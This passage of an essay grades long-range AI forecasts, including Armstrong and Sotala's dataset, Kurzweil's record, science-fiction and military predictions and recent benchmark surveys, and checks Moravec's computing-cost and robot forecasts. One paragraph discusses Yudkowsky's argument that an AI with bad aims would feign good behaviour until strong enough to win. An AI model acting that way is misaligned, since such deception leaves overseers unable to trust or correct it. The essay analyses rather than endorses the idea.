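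Vinge was more cautious about what follows the singularity. LessWrong's *Singularity* says Yudkowsky distinguishes Vinge's "Event Horizon" school from Good's "Intelligence Explosion". On a strict reading of Vinge, no one can foresee what happens after machines surpass us, so extinction is a possibility but not a forecast. The 2008 basement scenario is also a claim about the path, so by Yudkowsky's later standard it deserved little confidence.

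### What would count against the view

In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machines might have a ceiling. They would retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The chatbots of 2023 might have seemed to be at that level, but their successors improved beyond it.

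Vinge was more specific about what evidence to expect. He expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not going to happen, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Computing kept getting cheaper, so this evidence against him did not appear. The signs he expected if he was right, such as machines taking over higher-level jobs and ideas spreading faster, are less useful because ordinary technical progress would also produce them.

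Yudkowsky's scenario is harder to test in advance. Asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, he replied that it would take "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point" before the fastest changes. He would therefore expect slow progress until the jump. He did accept one dated test, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2022 he put the chance at at least 16 per cent, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it at 8 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it is not evidence about what goals machines will have.

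Yudkowsky's argument implies that a weak machine with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so he gives little weight to good behaviour as evidence of safety. But if bad behaviour by today's machines would be evidence that catastrophe is more likely, its absence must be at least slight evidence that catastrophe is less likely. He defended this rule of probability in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

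## How the forecasters' methods have been assessed

Moravec, Hanson and Yudkowsky all made claims about events decades away, and people who grade such claims disagree about how much they are worth. Some think forecasts that far ahead tell us almost nothing, because forecasters contradict each other and rarely find out in time whether they were right. Others think someone who considers technology carefully can do fairly well even thirty years ahead, getting perhaps half of the interesting predictions right. If the first group is correct, Moravec's and Hanson's successes were probably luck and give us no reason to put more trust in their other claims.

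### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Armstrong and Sotala. They used a collection of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) by searching literature published since 1950. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions by type (dates, scenarios, plans and general claims about the field) and by method, from causal models and trends to the speaker's authority.

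Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 forecasts to one year. He took the middle of a range, the year that someone gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, or for one slightly below human level, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. This makes the forecasts comparable but discards the uncertainty that forecasters expressed. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, so his forecast would count as failed while the window was still open.

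The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even among experts. Human-level AI was put between 16 and 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39 per cent). Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and these were spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had made no detectable improvement, and that recent forecasts might well share the errors of the old ones.

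They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data gave more support to the popular suspicion that forecasters always predict AI about twenty years ahead. A date that close is still exciting, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

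Forecasters may also have an innocent reason for repeatedly placing human-level AI the same number of years ahead. A forecaster might think that it has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already. It would then always have an even chance of arriving within about 23 years. The forecaster could honestly give that same answer every year for decades, and would be wrong only if the 3 per cent estimate was wrong.

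Armstrong and Sotala's second reason for distrusting the experts was that no one has practised predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because it can happen only once. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn the results, as chess players do. Experts can partly make up for a lack of practice by splitting the problem into parts, building a model and making interim predictions. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hanson's 1994 essay as an example of these better approaches, and Good's 1962 guess as one of relying on feeling.

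They were more critical of forecasts based on computing power. People are quite good at predicting "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, but bad at predicting when "insight" will come, such as a solution to the P versus NP problem in computer science. A forecaster who extends the trend in computing has to show that human-level AI needs only grind, and few try. Moravec did, but his evidence came from a few fields such as chess and vision.

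Armstrong and Sotala test forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in a way the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still have held. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's growth modes do worse on this test. If the industrial revolution depended on an accident, such as Martin Luther starting the Reformation, no regular schedule could have predicted its date. Hanson therefore has to assume either that the accident was bound to happen or that industry would have come without it. Many historians would reject this added assumption, though the need for it doesn't refute him.

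Chip makers also helped Moore's law hold by planning their investment around it, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This may partly explain why Moravec's hardware trend lasted so long, but no industry has a comparable plan to make the world economy double faster.

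### Why failed forecasts look short

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with the fifteen failed forecasts suffers from selection bias. A forecast can fail only once its date has passed, so short-range forecasts fail first.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict when AI will arrive. One says in ten years, another in twenty and the third in thirty. AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, so all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Three of these six failures were ten-year forecasts and only one was a thirty-year forecast, even though people made equal numbers of each. The failed forecasts are shorter on average only because the remaining longer ones have not yet come due.

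If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts in the real collection should have been shorter-range than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two groups had about the same range. This suggests that habits had changed, with fewer long-range forecasts among the recent ones, so the match does not show that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes. Sarma and colleagues quote the comparison without this objection, though they warn that the related finding about 15 to 25 years comes from limited data.

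AI Impacts compared early and late forecasts using a later version of the same collection. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted number of years until AI was 0.13, so the year accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in those predictions. Forecasts from before and after 2000 were also spread similarly. But most of the forecasts were made in the decade or two before the analysis, so the comparison provides little evidence about the longer run.

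All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones, each forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance that all six did so would be one in 64. But the median answer in the 1972 survey of computer scientists was fifty years, the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. The survey seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, which makes that median rough, but it covered more than sixty people instead of six. The early optimism may have been mainly limited to the few researchers who published dates.

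If forecasters keep predicting the same waiting time while decades of evidence come in, they are probably not using the evidence. AI Impacts considers this only weak evidence against the forecasts, because some reasonable views imply the same waiting time whenever the forecast is made. Moravec is a partial exception, because his predicted dates did not change after 1988 and so the wait he predicted grew shorter.

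### How few independent opinions there are

Published forecasts are a biased sample of what people think. Someone who expects AI in three hundred years has little reason to write an article about it. Sarma and colleagues also note that optimists may be more likely to join the field. Later writers then choose the most striking examples.

Muehlhauser found one real peak of hype about human-level machines, from 1956 to 1973. He had started from the common view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that current forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. He also found that people exaggerate some of the best-known predictions from the peak, including Simon's and the one that Minsky disowned. Some early writers were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before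 1980. He wrote that the period in which people and computers would need to work as partners might last 10 years or 500.

Muehlhauser thinks the second wave of excitement about AI, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that follow specialists' rules in a narrow field. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors who expected more such programs could be disappointed even if nobody had promised a machine as capable as a person. Critics who count the 1980s as another failed forecast of human-level AI are therefore counting a forecast that few experts made.

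Muehlhauser also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read each other's work. For example, the participants in Vinge's 1992 workshop adopted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. A mistake in a shared estimate would skew the dates of all the forecasts based on it.

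The 95 forecasts use only a handful of methods, several of which rest on the same trend in computing, so they are not 95 separate tests of whether anyone can predict AI. This weakens the sceptics' case, but also that of Moravec's supporters, because several writers' agreement on the 2020s or 2030s is not independent confirmation.

### Grading Kurzweil

Grading one person at a time avoids some of these problems but creates others. The usual test case is Kurzweil, who has published more dated predictions than almost anyone. He claims to have been right on 86 per cent of 147 of his predictions. He counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they were a year or two out. Without those 12, his score would be 78 per cent.

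Independent graders have given Kurzweil much lower scores. Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises two outside gradings of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. A 2013 project found that about as many of his predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. A 2020 follow-up rated 52 per cent of his predictions for 2019 outright false, and found almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. A stricter grader, who went through a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure, found 7 per cent correct.

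These graders' scores differ partly because they did not all grade the same list of predictions. Much of the remaining difference comes from how the predictions were worded. Suppose a forecaster writes in 1999 that by 2009 people will commonly talk to their computers instead of typing. A lenient grader can mark this correct by pointing to dictation software and telephone menus that understand speech, while a strict grader can mark it wrong by pointing to offices full of people typing. Both have their facts right, but they can disagree about the grade because the forecaster never said how many people would do this or how often. If 30 out of 100 forecasts are like this and 40 of the others are plainly correct, the strict grader will give a score of 40 per cent and the lenient grader 70 per cent.

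Some of Kurzweil's predictions leave less room for interpretation. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. That did not happen, and he later moved the date to about 2029.

Kurzweil got roughly half of his ten-year predictions right but only about a quarter of his twenty-year ones, which suggests that his method was less accurate over longer periods. He expected exponential growth in nearly every field, including fields such as medicine where the data did not show it. Moravec also used exponential curves but applied them mainly to the price of computing, for which he had decades of figures. Karnofsky describes Kurzweil's record as somewhere between mediocre and fine, and his predictions as too aggressive overall. He thinks that if AI does transform this century, Kurzweil will look broadly right but early.

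### Science fiction writers and military planners

Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, wanted to test forecasters who had not been chosen because they were famous for being right. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, made in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and scored each prediction as right, wrong or unclear. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend suggested.

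The first three columns below give Arb's count of predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The next three show how the score changes with the treatment of unclear cases. Hard predictions are those Arb rated 4 or 5, again excluding unclear cases.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Score without unclear cases | If unclear counts as wrong | If unclear counts as right | Hard predictions right |
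|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. He points out that all three wrote casually, without probabilities or much argument, and expects people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast to do better.

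The hit rates depend on how Arb interpreted each prediction. Heinlein predicted that a single radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, citing autopilots and an airborne military command post, then changed it to unclear after a reader objected, though the reader would have marked it wrong. Heinlein also wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, although the first satellite was launched in 1957, because the passage was about ordinary people retiring to the Moon. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

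Other graders, who start from lists of well-known futurists and grade their predictions as literally written, give far lower scores. One found that the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 per cent of the time and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while Steve Yegge, a software engineer who wrote about his own industry, was right 50 per cent of the time. The people who did badly tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. On this evidence, it is better to ask whether a forecaster knew the subject in detail. Moravec, who had spent his career programming robots, knew his subject well.

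A study of military technology forecasts also supports Karnofsky's optimism. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s or in 2000. One of the sources was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

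Several features of Kott and Perconti's study favoured the forecasters. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to assess, and they counted a technology as real if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, even if no army used it. The assessors worked for the organisation that such forecasts are meant to serve. The study also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps its most serious limitation. However, it put cautious forecasters at a disadvantage by removing phrases such as "if research makes enough progress" and grading their forecasts as if they had been sure.

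These choices also explain why an earlier study reached such a different result. Fye and colleagues (2013), whom Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. They counted a forecast as a success only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that allows about seven years either way. If the predicted weapon appeared in 2008, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. Forecasters may therefore be fairly good at predicting what engineers will build within thirty years but poor at predicting when.

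Kott and Perconti also found a large difference between subjects. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. A 2002 study of forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same pattern. About 80 per cent of their forecasts on computing and communication came true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The study attributed this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. By this standard, Moravec's forecast of the price of computing was easier to get right than his forecast of humanlike robots.

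About 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were right. Muehlhauser interprets them as having been 90 to 95 per cent confident, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts this but concludes that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of interesting long-range predictions right, then undermine them by sounding certain. The distinction between accuracy and confidence matters for grading Yudkowsky, because his critics object more to his near certainty of disaster than to his raising the possibility.

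### Forecasters who expected too little from AI

The older studies mostly warn against optimism about technology, but since 2021 AI forecasters have more often underestimated progress. That year the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which the best model then got 44 per cent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected 57 per cent by the middle of 2022, and the actual score was 67.5 per cent. Their forecasts were too low again in a second contest, and those of AI experts were even lower.

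A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that were settled first. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests.

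| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated AI in general would miss all four, so the results are not independent and the experts' real advantage is smaller. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from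 the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. This gives some support to Moravec's approach of finding a good trend and extending it. The support is weaker than it looks because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities over two or three years, and trends have much more time to break over thirty years.

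The tournament also compared forecasters' accuracy on the settled short-run questions with their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, but with only 38 questions, a weak link could easily be missed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many people's forecasts, including his own, with AI progress in the eighteen months after spring 2025. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems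 to have solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was almost thirty years too late. Armstrong and Sotala thought no one could predict when this kind of insight would come.

Other forecasters did much better over the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

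| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
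| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about scores on the FrontierMath test, on which Todd was far too low a few months later. The scores could therefore be foreseen, and whether "forecasters underestimated AI" depends on which forecasters one asks. Within the group, people who expected such machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. All of them found it harder to predict money and public opinion than test scores.

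At least one prominent forecast, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, assessed their own scenario and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75 per cent in July. Forecasters who grade themselves may be lenient, as Kurzweil was, but these two had, unusually, published numbers precise enough to be shown wrong. Kokotajlo also wrote a well-known forecast in 2021 of what 2026 would look like. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the 2021 forecast's technical claims held up but most of its political and cultural claims did not.

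None of these results measures the accuracy of forecasts of human-level AI itself. Sarma and colleagues make this their main criticism in a review that language models drafted and researchers then checked. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters have no settled cases to learn from, and skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over. The review also found that answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

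Forecast dates have moved much closer under every method reviewed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for a fairly modest definition of human-level AI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These shifts bring other forecasters' dates closer to those Moravec gave in 1988 and 1998. However, this is still only agreement among forecasts, and the newer forecasters have seen what language models can do, which Moravec had not.

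### What a fair grading needs

A grader should start with the forecast's original text, because secondhand versions drop conditions and change dates. Critics, for instance, gave Moravec's date for a sufficiently fast supercomputer as his date for human-level AI. A grader should also read the surrounding passage, which may show, for example, that "space travel" means retirement on the Moon.

A grader needs a rule for what counts as success, set before looking at what happened. The rule has to cover how late an event can happen and still count, how to treat unclear cases, and whether a working prototype is enough. Ideally, someone with no stake in the result applies it without knowing who made the forecast. These conditions can never be fully met for old forecasts, because everyone already knows what happened. A grader can at least publish the score under both a strict and a lenient rule, and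 distrust any conclusion that holds under only one.

A score also means little without a baseline. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent by one count, mainly by taking the cautious side of bets against people with dramatic expectations. That shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but it is not comparable with getting half of Asimov's harder predictions right. Simple rules, such as predicting no change or the continuation of a trend, make good baselines. For human-level AI, another is the habitual prediction that it is about twenty years away. In 1988 that would have meant 2008, whereas Moravec predicted about forty years, and his forecast has lasted much longer.

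Finally, the grader has to count every forecast the author made on the subject. Good gave at least four dates for an artificial brain or an ultraintelligent machine. Besides 1978 and 2000, he guessed in 1959 that it would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. An admirer in 2000 could have chosen to quote only the 1970 forecast, which could still have come true. Hanson's history of growth likewise produced dates from 1963 to 2162, and Moravec's first forecasts were for the 1980s and 2000. Each author was revising a single view, so the repeated guesses are not separate tests, but leaving out the early ones hides how much the view changed.

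A correct date is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill on its own. If twenty people spread their forecasts evenly over a century, one of them will be within about two and a half years of the right date by chance. People still discuss Moravec in 2026 partly because his dates look good, while many others who named a date have been forgotten. The evidence is stronger if the forecaster's reasons were also right. A grader can check this by testing the intermediate claims one at a time, such as how fast computing would get cheaper and what machines would be able to do at each speed.

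## Computing costs and machine abilities against the forecasts

Moravec made claims about the price of computing, the training of machines, the spread of robots and the date of human-level intelligence, and some have proved much more accurate than others. Each grade below uses his wording and date. Where he gave no date, the grade depends on whether events took the course he described.

| Claim | Made in | Due | By December 2026 | Grade |
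|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million buys 10 trillion operations a second | 1988 | Before 2010 | About $6 million did by 2004 | Right |
| $1,000 buys 10 trillion operations a second | 1988 | 2030 | It did by 2023, counting chips alone | Right |
| $1,000 buys 100 trillion operations a second | 1998 | Before 2030 | About 88 trillion at the end of 2025 | Nearly met |
| A cheap machine also has 100 million megabytes of memory | 1998 | Before 2030 | None comes close | Likely to fail |
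| AI research has to wait for cheap computers | 1998 | No date | Companies spend billions on chips for it | Wrong |
| Large computers train programs, and cheaper machines run the copies | 1998 | No date | Standard practice, mostly in data centres | Right in outline |
| Robots can do almost any simple chore | 2000 | About 2010 | Companies are running trials | Missed |
| Machines master theorems before hand-eye coordination and social interaction | 1998 | About 2048 for the last two | True of hands, less so of conversation | Partly right |
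| Robots learn to see and act first, and reasoning comes last | 2000 | No date | Reasoning came first | Wrong |
| Machines match people | 1988 | About 2028–2038 | Not yet | Open |

### What the money buys

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed for about $6 million by 2004, by connecting 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers. Moravec called the cost a record low.

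*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, gives a later date. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and that the actual year was 2008. His version of the forecast leaves out the price and predicts only that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. But leaving out the price should make the date earlier, and several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, so 2008 is too late with or without the price. Yudkowsky gives no source for the year. He may have been thinking of 2008 as the year a supercomputer first reached a quadrillion operations a second, a hundred times the forecast speed.

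Moravec's 1998 forecast is harder to check. He expected that before 2030, $1,000 would buy 100 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain. Epoch AI used the sales and prices of 24 kinds of AI chip to calculate how much computing buyers got per dollar. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number the chip works on, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for doing more operations on less precise numbers. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations a second. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the number of bits gives the most operations per second that $1,000 could buy. The last column assumes that this keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, as it has since 2023.

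| Length of each number | Operations a second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Reaches 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 175 trillion | Already passed |
| 16 bits | 88 trillion | Spring 2026 |
| 32 bits | 44 trillion at most | Early 2028 at best |

The 32-bit row is an upper bound, because makers of AI chips devote most of the circuitry to shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32 bits as its standard, but notes that developers usually train AI with less precise numbers, which are faster. A 16-bit number is accurate to about three decimal digits, which is enough for most of the work in a neural network. It is probably enough for Moravec's purpose too, since he allowed only 8 bits for each synapse. At 16-bit precision, his forecast came true in about 2026, some three years early.

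These prices cover only the chip, whereas Moravec meant a complete home computer. An H100, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 would buy only a small share of one. Adjusting for inflation helps his forecast, because $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025. The two corrections would move the date in opposite directions, probably by no more than a few years each.

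Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec thought a machine with the brain's abilities would need 100 terabytes of memory. An H100 performs about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, ten times his estimate for the brain, but it has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of his estimate. He expected computers to keep about one megabyte for each MIPS, because customers would consider whether the next dollar was better spent on speed or on memory. He named video processors as an exception, with far more speed than memory, and today's AI chips grew out of graphics processors.

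Memory speed matters as well as memory size. An H100 can read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second, so it has to do nearly 600 operations with each number to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model answering one person does only about two operations with each of its stored numbers for every word or part of a word it produces, so the circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Companies avoid this by answering many people at once, so that each number read from memory is used for all of them. A household robot with its own chip could not do that, and would get much less computing from its $1,000 than the peak figure.

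Moravec's forecast of the pace was also good. Computing power rose from the 500 MIPS of an AI researcher's machine in 1998 to 100 trillion operations a second in 2026, which is between seventeen and eighteen doublings, or one about every nineteen months. Kurzweil expected faster progress. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes him as predicting that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020, and that the average personal computer would equal a thousand brains by 2029. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, $1,000 still bought only about a third of a brain's worth in early 2023. At the current rate of improvement, it will buy about four brains' worth by the end of 2029.

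Moravec's assumptions about spending were less accurate than his calculations. He wrote in 1998 that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". Epoch AI's figures show that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, those chips could in theory perform as many operations as 50 million human brains. Developers did not wait for the $1,000 machine. They used far more computing than he thought one mind required, but still had not produced human-level intelligence.

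### Training in one place, use in many

Moravec came closer on how people would use large computers. In the same 1998 paper, he described big computers "at the factory" that would process large training sets under careful human supervision and distil the results into "efficient programs and arrays of settings". The makers would then copy these into huge numbers of robots with modest processors. This is a fair description of how modern AI models are made and used. A developer trains a model once on a large cluster of chips, producing an array of billions of numbers, called weights, that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run.

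Moravec had also noticed that learning became more useful as computers got faster. Programs for reading print in the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything from examples. Moravec expected the same shift in other areas, but he did not foresee how completely neural networks would replace the hand-designed modules he envisioned.

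Moravec's numbers for training were too low. He suggested a factory computer with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, which would perform 10^17 operations a second if the robot matched a human brain. At full speed, it could have trained GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, in about five weeks. Developers have since trained models with more than a thousand times as much computation, which would take the factory computer a century or more. Cotra later centred her model on the amount of computation needed for training.

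The copies also mostly run in a different place from the one he imagined. People usually reach a model over the internet, and the computing happens in a data centre. Robots are closer to what he imagined. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported in December 2026 that Amazon had built a robot model with 62 billion weights that was already running on 500 robots.

### Robots sixteen years late

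In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) described four generations of "universal robots", which people would program for different jobs as they do computers. He matched each generation to an animal whose brain had similar computing power.

| Generation | MIPS | What it can do | Date in the 2000 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed | "Perhaps by 2010" |
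| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn on the job from success and failure | None |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation, and learn by imitation | None |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly | None |

The article gives a date only for the first generation. Moravec puts the last at 2040, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes. If the generations are evenly spaced, the mouse generation would arrive in about 2020 and the monkey generation in about 2030.

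One of his smaller forecasts, a robot vacuum cleaner, was very accurate. He imagined it would be low enough to fit under some furniture, learn its way around a home, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Robot vacuums that map a home and empty themselves have been on sale since 2018. He expected their success to lead to machines with arms that dusted and picked things up, then to larger robots with better hands, and finally to the first universal robot. The vacuum cleaners sold in the millions, but the robots with arms did not follow by 2010.

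He said elsewhere that by that year robots as big as people would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. In the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics began offering robots for almost the same chores in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, they vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it would have to work nearly 1,700 paid hours to earn that back, even if running it cost nothing. Experts told CBS that wider use would take years.

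Sales of humanoid robots are rising quickly from a low base. Makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 and TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100. Even the higher count is tiny compared with the hundred million potential customers Moravec envisioned for household robots.

Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. In April 2026 the market analysts IDC (2026) estimated that more than 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year, but this need not mean a sudden change, because commercial uses include robots that greet visitors at shops. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the growth in the third quarter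 to theme parks, shops and public venues. Warehouse work is still mostly planned. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year target that depends on successful trials.

Slow computers do not explain the delay. By Moravec's own estimate, a typical personal computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, twice the speed his lizard-level robot needed. A thousand dollars now buys hardware with a peak speed close to his figure for a human, but robots are only beginning to do the chores he expected of the lizard-level robot. This is the clearest failure of his view that machines gain abilities when the hardware is fast enough.

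Moravec's article contains a better explanation, which is that robots must be very reliable to succeed commercially. Early industrial robots worked well for weeks but still failed commercially, because after a month one would wedge itself in a corner, wander off or roll over an employee's foot. Customers wanted at least six months between mistakes. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer and ask again, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil once a month is useless in a kitchen. Moravec knew from his own field how demanding this standard was, but he seems to have underestimated how long robots would take to meet it in work more varied than driving around a building.

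### Which abilities came first

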